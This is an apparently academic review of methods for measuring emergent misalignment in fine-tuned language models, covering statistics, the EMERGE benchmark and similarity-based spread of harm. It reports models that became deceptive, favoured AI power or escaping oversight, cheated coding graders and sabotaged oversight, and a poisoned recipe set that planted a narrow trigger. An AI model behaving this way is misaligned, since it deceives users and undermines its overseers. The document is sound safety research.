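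A model can also bring its training domain into answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues took the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has had no assistant training, and fine-tuned it on insecure code. When they asked what it would do as ruler of the world, some answers listed benign plans but included a command that deletes a computer's files. They did not count these answers as emergent misalignment, because the model was repeating what it had learned in training, and they raised the minimum coherence score from 50 to 95 to filter them out.

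The judge and its cutoffs should stay the same for every copy. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers with different judges and slightly different rules for answers exactly at the cutoff, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. That range is wider than many of the differences between source harms.

### How many answers to collect

Suppose that one copy gives a harmful answer 20% of the time and another 10% of the time. A researcher who wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting this gap, at the usual 5% significance level needs n independent answers from each copy:

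n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The next bracket is a measure of how much the answers vary, and the denominator is the square of the gap between the two rates. Rare harms can require more answers, even though those answers vary less, because the gaps between rates are usually small. Telling a 6% rate from a 2% rate takes about 370 answers.

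These figures assume independent answers, but researchers usually give a model each prompt many times. Misalignment varies across prompts, as Zhang and colleagues observed, so ten answers to one prompt are less informative than one answer to each of ten prompts. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. With ten answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, which raises the 196 answers to about 725, or 73 prompts with ten answers each. This figure is cautious because giving both copies the same prompts cancels some of the variation between prompts.

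Collecting more answers to the same few prompts adds little information. With the same correlation, 100 answers to each of the eight usual questions (800 in total) provide about as much information as 26 independent answers. According to Gupta and colleagues, many studies of emergent misalignment use about 50 questions, and some use fewer than ten.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* used 168 prompts with eight answers each, or 1,344 answers per model. The misalignment rates were 26.8% for a model trained on medical advice, 34.5% for finance and 27.3% for sports. If all the answers were independent, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 1.8 percentage points between two such models. With a correlation of 0.3 between answers to the same prompt, that difference would be about 3.1 points. The 7.7-point gap between the finance and medical models is probably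 too large to be chance even with that correlation, but the 0.5-point gap between the medical and sports models is too small to distinguish them in either case.

Because a crossing involves two gaps, 80% power for each gives only about a 64% chance of detecting both. Using 90% power for each raises that chance to 81%. If each gap is between rates of 20% and 10%, this takes about 263 independent answers per copy on each test harm, or roughly 970 with ten answers per prompt and the same correlation.

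### Why the training run is the unit

With enough answers, a researcher can show that one particular copy trained on insecure code is more deceptive than one trained on medical advice. A claim about insecure code and medical advice as source harms also has to hold for new copies trained on the same datasets. Those copies will differ from the first ones because the random seed determines, among other things, the adapter's starting values and the order of the examples.

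In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, training on insecure code significantly misaligned three of the 12 open models in one run but not in the other. Dubiński and colleagues found even larger differences between runs when they repeatedly trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler set with an added instruction meant to contain the effect. On the same test prompt, the resulting models called themselves Hitler in anywhere from 0% to 90% of their answers.

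For a source harm with a true average rate p, tested in k training runs with n independent answers from each, the variance of the measured average is approximately

σ² / k + p(1 − p) / (kn)

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rate from run to run. Collecting more answers per run reduces only the second term. Suppose that σ is 5 percentage points. With one run per source harm, the typical chance difference between two source harms is about 7 points, even with unlimited answers, so a gap of 10 points is weak evidence. With plenty of answers per run, about six runs per source harm would give at least 80% power to detect that gap. If σ were 10 points, it would take about 17.

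The number of runs varies widely between studies. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) generally repeats each experiment three times. Betley and colleagues tested ten fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o when they studied the format of answers. Domingues and colleagues trained one copy for each combination of model and training set, so their confidence intervals do not include the variation between runs.

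Repeated runs on one file of bad medical advice support a claim only about that file, because another file might contain more blatant errors or come from a different author. A claim about bad medical advice in general needs several independently written files.

Testing four source harms in two formats, with a matched control for each and six runs per training set, requires 96 fine-tuned copies, even with only one harmful training set per harm and format. If that is too much, it is usually better to collect fewer answers from each copy than to cut the number of runs.

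## Measuring whether different bad behaviours rise together

The rank-order test needs a separate rate for each test harm, but most studies of emergent misalignment report one overall rate. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark, EMERGE, that instead reports a profile, a list of scores for different kinds of bad behaviour. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 harmful training sets and tested the resulting 104 copies for eight behaviours.

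### How EMERGE scores a model

EMERGE has 3,202 prompts from existing safety tests, about 400 for each behaviour, and every copy answers each prompt ten times. Each discrimination prompt describes an ambiguous scene involving people from different social groups, followed by a question that invites a guess based on a stereotype. The deception prompts pressure the model to deny a fact. No prompts are directly about extremist movements. The closest behaviours tested are discrimination, abusive content and anti-human sentiment, which includes agreeing that AI should gain power or escape human oversight.

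The scoring treats refusals differently depending on the behaviour being measured. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the refusal counts as a harmless answer because refusing is the right response. The scoring leaves out refusals of factual questions because they give no answer to check.

The benchmark also excludes prompts on the subject of the training data. If fewer than 100 prompts remain for a behaviour, Domingues and colleagues drop that behaviour for that training set. One training set directly teaches hallucination and another directly teaches sycophancy, and they leave out each behaviour from the results for the set that teaches it.

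Two judges from different companies, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini, score every answer. If a model shows behaviour b at a rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, the shift is

Δ_b = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

The denominator is the headroom, the most that the rate could have risen. Gemma-4-31B, for instance, gave deceptive answers 70.3% of the time before any harmful training, and fine-tuning raised that by an average of 12.3 percentage points. These figures give a shift of 0.123 / 0.297, or about 0.41. The published figure is slightly higher, at 0.425, because Domingues and colleagues calculate the shift separately for each judge and training set before averaging.

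| Behaviour | What counts as bad | Average shift after harmful training | Average shift in the matched controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Denying a fact under pressure | 0.429 | −0.114 |
| Hallucination | Stating falsehoods as fact | 0.254 | 0.029 |
| Discrimination | Guessing from a stereotype | 0.236 | −0.007 |
| Anti-human sentiment | Favoring AI power or less human oversight | 0.232 | 0.002 |
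| Abusive content | Writing or endorsing insults and hate | 0.213 | −0.001 |
| Dangerous content | Helping with crimes or violence | 0.175 | −0.016 |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's wrong answer or matching their politics | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| CBRN risk | Giving hazardous knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 0.042 | −0.021 |

Harmful training raised all eight behaviours on average, while the matched controls barely changed, apart from becoming less deceptive. The one exception among the controls was Ministral-3-14B, which had an average shift of 0.275 after training on secure code. Some of its apparent misalignment after training on insecure code may therefore come from training on code of any kind.

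### What the usual rate captures and misses

Domingues and colleagues also gave all 104 copies the eight usual questions. The misalignment rate on those questions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average shift, so it is a good guide to the overall size of the change. The rate on a longer set of 56 questions had a correlation of 0.90.

The rate is a poorer guide to which behaviours changed, leaving 40.5% of the variance in the profiles unexplained. Domingues and colleagues treated two rates as matching if they were within 5 percentage points. Among the 1,317 pairs of copies with matching rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The largest difference in each pair had a median of 0.28, compared with 0.07 when they tested a single copy on different samples of the prompts. Among the pairs that differed by more than 0.20, the largest difference was in deception for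 63% and in discrimination for 21%.

Averaged over the eight models, copies trained on insecure code scored zero on the usual eight questions, but their discrimination shift was 0.18. Copies trained on flawed mathematics answers also scored zero and had a deception shift of 0.31. A zero on these questions therefore does not show that the training was harmless.

A single disposition could still explain these mismatches if deception starts to rise at a lower level of that disposition than harmful answers to the eight questions do. Two lightly affected copies could then both score zero on the questions even if one was much more deceptive than the other. The profiles did differ most among copies with low or moderate rates, which made up 86 of the 104. Five copies with rates between 45% and 48% had similar profiles, but Domingues and colleagues note that heavily misaligned copies may have less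 room to differ.

### How many quantities vary

The estimate of 1.63 independent dimensions, out of a possible eight, comes from a separate analysis of the same copies. Domingues and colleagues split the variation among them into eight uncorrelated components. If p_k is the share of the variance in component k, the effective number of dimensions is

D = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₈²)

The first three components explained 77.5%, 9.8% and 4.1% of the variance. All eight behaviours contributed to the first component in the same direction, while deception dominated the second and CBRN risk dominated the third. The effective number of components was 1.63, compared with 7.38 when Domingues and colleagues shuffled the behaviour labels to find the null value.

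This is strong evidence of a common pattern, but it concerns differences between models rather than between source harms. Before the calculation, Domingues and colleagues subtracted each training set's average profile from the profiles of the copies trained on it, which removed any average difference between, for example, insecure code and bad medical advice. The remaining variation was mostly because some models are more susceptible than others, and a susceptible model gets worse at nearly everything. Two extreme models, Ministral-3-14B (average shift 0.565) and Qwen3.8-27B (0.001), probably account for much of the pattern. A study of source harms would need to subtract each model's average profile instead and then compare the training sets.

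The link between deception and the other behaviours also seems to depend on the training set. After training on wrong science answers, the models with the largest overall shifts tended to be the most affected on deception, with a rank correlation of 0.90. After training on insecure code, the correlation was −0.19. Each correlation comes from only eight models, so the exact values are unreliable.

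Models without harmful fine-tuning show a similar pattern. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 of them in 904 realistic scenarios covering 37 behaviours. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others, except that models that scored better on self-preservation tended to score worse overall. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) likewise found that refusals of different kinds of harmful request vary mostly along one dimension, and concluded that models refuse them through a shared mechanism.

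Correlations alone can't support that conclusion. A developer who works hard to prevent one kind of harm probably works hard to prevent the others, so their models would do well on tests for all of them even if each harm had its own mechanism. Comparisons between models in EMERGE have the same problem. Only a comparison between differently trained copies of one model can show whether changing one behaviour changes the rest.

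### Applying the rank-order test

The published tables give each model's scores averaged over the 13 training sets. Some pairs of models do cross:

| Model | Deception, shift | Deception, rise in points | Anti-human sentiment, shift | Anti-human sentiment, rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.425 | 12.3 | 0.066 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.334 | 14.1 | 0.244 | 24.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.587 | 35.3 | 0.241 | 24.1 |
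| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.446 | 23.7 | 0.354 | 35.4 |

Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-32B swap order between the two behaviours only when the shifts are adjusted for headroom, meaning how much further each model's rate could rise. Gemma-4-31B then has the larger deception shift because it started with less headroom, but Qwen3-32B rose more on both behaviours in percentage points. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B swap order on both scales, and the gaps between them are far larger than the uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

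A single disposition could still produce that crossing, because the copies come from different original models. At the same level of that disposition, Gemma might lie more readily than Llama but express less hostility to people.

Averages for each training set come closer to a proper test, because the same eight models were trained on every set. Domingues and colleagues found that the eight-question rate and the average shift ranked 21% of pairs of training sets in opposite orders, or about 16 of the 78 possible pairs. For example, copies trained to hallucinate gave misaligned answers to 8% of the usual questions and had an average shift of 0.31, while copies trained on wrong financial advice had a rate of 18% but less than half that shift.

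This apparent crossing has other possible explanations. The usual question about making money quickly overlaps with the financial training, and it alone can add up to 12.5 points to the rate, more than the 10-point gap between the two sets. The average shifts also cover different behaviours, because the exclusions removed sycophancy, CBRN risk and hallucination itself from the hallucination set's average, leaving only five. Judging by the averages in the first table, using those five instead of all eight would raise the figure by about 20%. That is too little to explain a more than twofold difference, but it could reverse the order of closer pairs.

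Averaging scores over models can create a crossing even if every model follows a single disposition. This could happen if one training set affected a single model severely while another affected all eight mildly. Separate scores for each combination of model and training set would avoid this problem.

Combining results from different studies gives another possible crossing. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. Misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, but honesty fell only from 56.3% to 46.2% on MASK, the test from which EMERGE takes its deception prompts. If every answer not scored as honest counts as deceptive, the deception shift is 0.101 / 0.563, or about 0.18. The flawed mathematics set produced a larger deception shift, 0.31, with no misaligned answers to the usual questions. However,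 the mathematics figures are averages over eight models, and the two studies altered and scored the prompts differently. A fair comparison would train one copy of the same model on each set and score both copies the same way.

Wang and colleagues found a similar difference in models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks by exploiting flaws in the grading. These models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage human oversight but, unlike the models trained on bad advice, did not become broadly misaligned. This would be a crossing only if the cheating models were also more deceptive than comparable models trained on bad advice.

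### Refusing harmful requests and volunteering harm

Betley and colleagues compared models trained on insecure code with models trained to comply with harmful requests. The code-trained models typically still refused explicit requests for harmful material, but they gave harmful answers to innocent questions. The compliance-trained models helped with harmful requests but did not show the same broad misalignment.

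If a single disposition controlled both behaviours, the model that volunteered more harm should also have complied more often. It complied less often, which is the pattern the rank-order test is meant to detect. But the second group was trained to comply, so its high compliance score does not count as emergent misalignment. A strict version of the test would need another valid measure on which the compliance-trained models were worse.

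The contrast still shows that a model can learn to help with harmful requests without becoming generally malicious, and that it can produce harmful content unasked while still refusing most harmful requests. A developer who checks only whether a fine-tuned model refuses dangerous requests could therefore miss emergent misalignment. Profiles should separate compliance with harmful requests from harm the model produces unasked. In EMERGE, dangerous content and CBRN risk mainly measure how a model responds to requests for harmful material, whereas a discrimination prompt does not ask the model to be prejudiced.

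### What can imitate a difference in profile

Two copies trained on the same data with different random seeds might have different profiles. EMERGE has only one copy for each combination of model and training set, so the 0.07 benchmark for chance differences does not include that variation.

The choice of prompts within a behaviour can have a similar effect. EMERGE measures sycophancy in three ways, with average shifts of 0.248 for matching a user's politics, 0.125 for agreeing with a user's wrong answer, and 0.005 for abandoning a correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?" For copies trained on political opinions, the exclusions remove all of the political prompts. With those average shifts, this would cut the sycophancy score from about 0.13 to about 0.07. Such a copy could look less sycophantic than one trained on car advice simply because it answered different prompts. Comparing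 the two copies only on prompts that both answered would remove this problem.

Deception results need particular care because the original models already gave deceptive answers 40% to 70% of the time, and the headroom formula magnifies changes from such a high starting point. The formula can make deception look like the main effect of a training set when another behaviour rose by more percentage points. It cannot create a crossing among copies of one model tested on the same prompts, because a copy with a higher deception rate always gets a higher shift.

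Lost ability is another possible cause, because a model that has forgotten facts will give more false answers even if its tendency to deceive people has not increased. Ministral-3-14B, the most affected model in EMERGE, also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability. Across all the copies, though, such losses correlated only weakly with the behaviours that have a correct answer. The strongest correlation was −0.27, for hallucination. Incoherence is harder to rule out. Qwen3-8B's share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 points, and the scores exclude incoherent answers. If fine-tuning made some kinds of answer incoherent more often than others, that alone would change the profile.

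The scoring rule also affects the measured misalignment rate. When Gupta and colleagues scored a model trained on legal data, the rate was 26.87% if a score of exactly 30 counted as aligned and 42.00% if it counted as misaligned, because about 15% of the answers scored exactly 30. The difference disappeared when they averaged the possible scores for each answer, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each score. The rate was then 32.71% under either rule. EMERGE also uses this type of averaging.

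Rank orders can vary less between judges than the rates themselves. For Gupta and colleagues' aesthetic and scatological models, GPT-4o mini gave misalignment rates of 3.72% and 3.15%, while GPT-5 mini gave 8.02% and 5.18%. Both judges rated the aesthetic model worse, but the gap was about five times as large with GPT-5 mini. Using GPT-4o mini for the aesthetic model and GPT-5 mini for the scatological one would have reversed the order. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, two judges scored the same 100 answers and ranked them in broadly similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.60. But the gap between the average scores for insecure-code and secure-code models was 1.04 points with one judge and 0.54 with the other.

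A profile is harder to measure than a single rate because the judge has to recognize the type of harm as well as its presence. In Petrova and Burden's study, the judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with people's, but their agreement on which specific faults a response contained was only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. EMERGE reduces this problem by giving the judge separate instructions for each behaviour. Even so, its judges agreed least with a human annotator on CBRN risk and deception, the two behaviours that departed most from the common pattern. Agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.30 for both judges on CBRN risk, and 0.44 and 0.36 on deception. These figures come from only about 22 answers per behaviour. Random errors would largely cancel out over thousands of answers, but if a judge consistently misread what counts as deception, deception could look more separate from the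 other harms than it is.

The format of the answers can also distort the comparison. Domingues and colleagues cite Dickson's *The Devil in the Details* (2025), which found that misalignment rates are highly sensitive to format. If a code-trained copy is tested for deception in code and for discrimination in conversation, while an advice-trained copy gets the reverse, format alone could make their scores cross, with each copy scoring higher on one of the harms. Both copies should therefore answer every set of prompts in both formats, and a crossing should count as evidence that the harms are separate only if it appears within each format.

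## Predicting which questions will get harmful answers

A model with emergent misalignment gives harmful answers to some questions and good answers to others. If the fourth hypothesis is right and harm spreads by similarity, the model should give harmful answers mostly to questions that resemble the training data. A researcher could then identify the risky questions before fine-tuning the model. Li and colleagues tested this prediction.

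### Distance from the training data

The researchers started with 2,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots on the comparison site Chatbot Arena. Many such prompts leave little room for a harmful answer. To filter those out, the researchers told a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer every prompt in an evil way, and kept the 822 prompts whose answers scored above 50 out of 100 for harm.

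They then ran each model, before any harmful training, on the prompts in a training set and recorded the activation at each prompt's last token. The average of these activations is the center of the training data. A new prompt's distance from that center is 1 minus the cosine similarity between its activation and the center. If activations had only two numbers and the center were (3, 1), a prompt at (2, 1) would have a distance of about 0.01 and a prompt at (1, 3) a distance of 0.4.

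Next, they fine-tuned the model, collected its answers to the 822 prompts, and had GPT-5.4 score them for harm. They did this for 12 combinations of model and training set: four with insecure code, four with bad medical advice, two with extreme-sports advice and two with risky financial advice. For each combination, they sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20, and compared the groups' average distances with their average harm scores.

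The fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to groups of prompts that were closer to the training data, with a mean rank correlation between distance and harm of −0.73. For the original models' answers to the same prompts, the correlation was −0.07, even though those harm scores could also vary by more than 20 points, so fine-tuning produced the pattern.

Averaging scores in groups of 20 makes the relationship look tighter than it is for single prompts, because it removes most of the variation that distance does not explain. The linear correlation across groups was −0.72. If the underlying relationship is a straight line with random scatter, a correlation of about −0.22 across individual prompts would produce that figure, and distance would explain about 5% of the variation between prompts. Li and colleagues also reported the layer with the strongest correlation for each combination,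 although they found the same pattern across many layers.

The judge's scores had an average rank correlation of about 0.60 with those of Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same as with human scores. Random errors in its scores are unlikely to have created the result, because they weaken correlations. A consistent bias could strengthen the correlation, for example if the judge scored bad advice more harshly than equally harmful answers of other kinds.

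### Questions that leave room for harm

Some prompts leave more room for harmful answers than others, whatever the training data. A request for advice, for example, allows many more answers than a request to translate a sentence. Li and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 rate how open-ended each prompt was, meaning how much freedom it gave the model. For insecure code, open-ended prompts did not strongly tend to be closer to the training data, so open-endedness cannot easily explain the result. For the three advice sets, open-ended prompts did strongly tend to be closer. A model trained on bad advice might therefore do most harm on nearby prompts either because they resemble its training data or because they leave the most room for harm.

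Open-endedness may make little difference until a model tends to give harmful answers, so the near-zero correlation in the original models does not rule out an effect after fine-tuning. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 label 240 prompts, based only on their text, as leaving low, medium or high room for a coherent harmful answer. After fine-tuning, prompts with higher labels tended to get more misaligned answers. The high group included one of the usual test questions, in which a user says she has had enough of her husband.

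Zhang and colleagues predicted a harmlessness score for each question, averaged over 50 or 100 answers. They recorded the model's activation on each question before fine-tuning, measured its strength along 150 random directions, and fitted a regression from those 150 numbers to the score after fine-tuning. On questions not used in the fitting, the regression explained 39% to 52% of the variation in scores for models trained on risky financial advice, and 22% to 38% for a model trained on insecure code.

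The regression probably predicts better than distance alone would, but it does not test whether resemblance to the training data matters. It uses no information about that data and is fitted to the fine-tuned model's own scores, so it could just be detecting open-ended questions. Some questions also get worse answers from the raw text predictor that was later trained into the assistant. On the larger question sets, its scores had an average correlation of 0.30 with those of the fine-tuned models. However, Zhang and colleagues note that models fine-tuned on different training sets scored differently on the same questions, which properties of the questions alone cannot explain.

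Comparing two copies of one model would separate the effect of a question's resemblance to the training data from the effect of how much room it leaves for harm. For each question, a researcher could subtract the harm score of the copy trained on medical advice from that of the copy trained on code, then do the same with the question's distances from the two training sets. Anything the question adds equally to both scores would cancel out. If resemblance matters, the code-trained copy should do relatively worse on questions closer to the code. Li and colleagues trained both Olmo-3.1-32B and Gemma-3-27B on these two sets, but they report a separate correlation for each copy, not this comparison.

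### Which kind of resemblance matters

Two prompts can share a topic, such as medicine, or a task, such as summarizing a text. To separate the two, Askin and colleagues wrote harmful training sets for every combination of three topics (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). In one example that combines finance with summarization, the user supplies a passage on the risks of holding too much of an employer's stock, and the harmful reply summarizes it as a recommendation to do so.

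They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each of the 12 sets and tested every copy on all 12 combinations. Misalignment was usually highest when the test prompts had the same task as the training data, and changing the topic made much less difference. Misalignment also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both let the model tell the user what to do. Harmful behavior therefore seems to spread more to similar tasks than to similar topics. This agrees with the finding that rewriting a training set in another format roughly halved its effect. A model trained on malicious code might give little harmful advice because writing code and advising people are different tasks, even if the two kinds of harm are closely connected.

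Askin and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on artificial sequences so that they could control the similarities exactly. Each task had two valid answers, such as the first item that appeared only once and the first item that appeared more than once. They trained the models to prefer the first kind of answer everywhere, then gave them ten training steps on the second kind, using one task and one topic. For that task, the second answer became 84 to 93 percentage points more common in all five topics, including one almost unrelated to the training topic. For the other five tasks, the increase ranged from about zero to 78 points.

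Neither answer in these experiments is harmful, so a change can spread unevenly without anything like an evil character. For the same reason, the experiments cannot show whether harmful training adds one. Across six tasks, the better the model had learned a task beforehand, the more the new answers spread to other topics. Six tasks are too few to establish a general rule, but one possible explanation is that a well-learned task relies on the same internal computation whatever the topic. The effect of prior learning might also help explain why, in Turner and colleagues' experiments, insecure code misaligned the version of Qwen specialized in code but not the general-purpose version.

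Resemblance also depends on how a researcher measures it. For Gemma trained on insecure code, Li and colleagues found that using straight-line distance reversed the result, so that prompts farther from the training data got more harmful answers. Gemma's activations pointed in nearly the same direction but varied greatly in length, and straight-line distance mostly reflected length, which cosine distance ignores.

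Neither measure captures the effect of small changes in wording. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the ends of the eight usual questions, which left their meaning largely intact. The average harm scores for versions of the same question had a spread of 52 to 74 points, depending on the model. Cosine distance barely correlated with these changes in score (−0.06 to −0.12 in three fine-tuned models). It did little better for paraphrases.

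A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's harm scores on the 822 prompts worked better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 for the added tokens and 0.33 to 0.42 for paraphrases. But fitting it requires answers from the fine-tuned model, so this method cannot identify risky questions before fine-tuning. The results support similarity as an explanation for broad differences between questions, but not for why one wording of a question gets a much worse answer than another.

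### Comparing fine-tuning with an instruction to be evil

Li and colleagues also used distance to test the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil character. They compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original versions of those models, which they made harmful either by instructing them to be evil in a system prompt or by first showing them eight harmful answers to the usual test questions. They used all 2,000 Chatbot Arena prompts for this comparison because they had used an evil instruction to help select the smaller set.

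The table gives the correlation between a prompt's distance from the insecure code and the harmfulness of its answer. A negative number means that prompts closer to the code tended to get more harmful answers.

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown eight harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.856 | −0.079 | +0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | −0.644 | −0.280 | −0.005 |
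| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | −0.645 | −0.663 | +0.773 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.836 | +0.693 | +0.720 |
| Mean correlation | −0.745 | −0.082 | +0.429 |
| Mean harm score (0–100) | 27.7 | 49.9 | 17.5 |

Only fine-tuning gave a clear negative correlation in all four models. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is fundamentally different from a change of persona. The evidence for this is weaker than the averages suggest. The evil instruction had a mean correlation of −0.082, but the correlation was strongly negative in Olmo and strongly positive in Gemma. In Olmo, the instruction produced the same pattern as fine-tuning.

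An instruction to be evil also applies explicitly to every answer, so there is no reason for its effect to weaken as questions become less like code that the model has never seen. The effect of a character learned from examples could weaken as questions become less like them, because the examples also contain information about when to adopt the character. The comparison shows that fine-tuning usually does not act like an instruction to be evil, but the model may still have acquired a general disposition.

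The eight harmful answers are also a poor test of a general character. They answer conversational questions, which are probably far from insecure code in the model's activations. If harm spread by similarity here too, the model would imitate these answers most on similar prompts, and harm would increase with distance from the code, as it did in three of the four models. Measuring each prompt's distance from the eight questions would test this explanation.

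### A shared disposition that depends on the prompt

A single disposition could still produce the distance pattern if prompts close to the training data activate it more strongly. In the notation of the rank-order test, the rate of harm j for a copy trained on source harm i, on prompts at distance d, would be

r(i,j,d) = f_j(a(i) · g(d))

where g(d) decreases as the distance grows. The disposition has the same level a(i) throughout, but less of it affects distant prompts. Every kind of harm would become rarer with distance, and nearby prompts could draw kinds of harm that were absent from the training data.

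Dubiński and colleagues produced a clear example of such a trigger. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When they changed "road trip" to "fishing trip" in the prompt "I feel bored on a road trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. For a question about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% were.

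Advising someone to eat something toxic on a fishing trip would be close to the trained behaviour, but making money at sea has little to do with recipes. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models can learn "conditional personas", which appear only in certain contexts. But their training data taught the model to distinguish fish from everything else, and most harmful training sets contain no such contrast. The experiment shows only that a broad disposition can have a narrow trigger.

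Matching prompts by their distance from the training data would help separate this explanation from pure spread by similarity. Suppose a code-trained copy is more deceptive than a medically trained copy but praises extremists less. A researcher could repeat the comparison using only deception and extremism prompts at similar distances from both training sets. If the copies no longer rank in opposite orders on the two harms, a shared disposition with a trigger could explain the original result. If they still do, at least one harm must depend on something besides that disposition and distance.

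Retraining misaligned models on good answers gives some evidence that their harmful answers come from a shared disposition. Askin and colleagues trained their misaligned copies on good answers from each of the 12 combinations. Most of these sets reduced misalignment to nearly zero on a broad range of questions, even when their task differed from that of the harmful data. If each kind of request had its own harmful tendency, training on good summaries should do little to correct bad advice. But training on good answers may hide a harmful tendency instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations, and the models still gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues from the code.

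### Looking for the link in training updates

Activations show how a model represents a prompt, but harmful behaviors could also be linked through how training changes the weights. An example's gradient describes the small change to the weights that training on it would make. If insecure code and hostile opinions have similar gradients, training on one should make the other more likely, even if the texts look very different.

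In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for this similarity in versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B fine-tuned on insecure code. They compared the gradients of each model's harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming with the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example is more similar to the harmful answers than a randomly chosen secure one. This probability would be 0.5 if neither kind of example tended to be more similar.

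The probability was 0.604 for Qwen and 0.865 for Mistral, compared with 0.552 and 0.431 in the original models, before the harmful fine-tuning. The connection was weak or absent when training began, which counts against the idea that insecure code acts on a disposition already linked to these answers. However, the measurement covers only the last four blocks of each model and could miss a connection in the middle layers, where Li and colleagues measured distance.

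The connection also depended on the model. The fine-tuned Mistral still scored 0.832 with Qwen's harmful answers in place of its own. The fine-tuned Qwen scored 0.247 with Mistral's, which means secure code was usually the closer match. If both models shared a single pattern of harm, the result should not reverse like this.

Even the high score for Mistral could be due to the fine-tuned models having already trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones, since learning an example changes its gradient. Repeating the comparison with insecure examples the models had never seen would show how much of the apparent link comes from this difference in training.

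## Measuring whether harmful topics cluster in an ordinary model

Training a model on insecure code might affect its behavior on other harmful topics because the ordinary model already represents harmful topics similarly before any harmful fine-tuning. If requests for malware, extremist propaganda and reckless advice all shift the ordinary model's activations in the same direction, the model has something like a general representation of harm that fine-tuning could act on.

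### From prompts to category directions

The researcher collects harmful prompts in each category and harmless prompts for comparison, then records the model's activations at a fixed layer and token. Each category's direction is its mean activation minus the mean activation for the harmless prompts. The researcher compares these directions by cosine similarity.

With many categories, a table of cosines is hard to read, since 55 categories form 1,485 pairs. A common summary is the effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions it takes to reproduce all the category directions. The researcher stacks the n directions into a matrix and applies singular value decomposition, a standard method that splits a matrix into independent patterns with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest. The effective rank is the smallest K for which

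(σ₁² + … + σ_K²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_n²) ≥ τ

The threshold τ is the share of the variance that the patterns must cover, often 95%. If three categories give squared strengths of 9, 1 and 1, the first pattern covers 82% of the variance and the first two cover 91%, so the effective rank is 1 at a threshold of 80% but 3 at 95%. An effective rank of 1 means that the category directions lie close to a single line, which looks like strong evidence for a single representation of harm.

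### Why unrelated harms can have a cosine of 0.5

Suppose that malware, bad advice, extremism and harmless prompts have nothing in common, so their mean activations are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Subtracting the harmless mean gives (1, 0, 0, −1) for malware and (0, 0, 1, −1) for extremism. The dot product of these directions is 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine similarity is 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5. This similarity comes entirely from subtracting the same harmless mean from both.

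This also lowers the effective rank. With n unrelated categories, the strongest pattern is the average of their directions. Each direction has a squared length of 2, and its component along the average has a squared length of 1 + 1/n. The strongest pattern therefore accounts for (n + 1) / (2n) of the variance, which is 51% for 55 categories. If the directions were at right angles, it would account for less than 2%.

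The null value for such a comparison is therefore 0.5, not zero. Random directions are a misleading benchmark because two of them in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Against that benchmark, 0.5 would look like overwhelming evidence of a link. The table gives null values for 11 unrelated categories. The last column assumes that each category has its own harmless prompts and that the resulting directions are at right angles and equally long.

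| Comparison | One shared harmless set | Separate harmless set for each category |
|---|---|---|
| Two categories | 0.50 | 0 |
| One category and the average of all 11 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Two categories, after removing the average direction from both | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Each category's direction is similar to the average partly because the average includes it. After the average direction is removed, the remainders sum to zero, so they have to point slightly away from one another.

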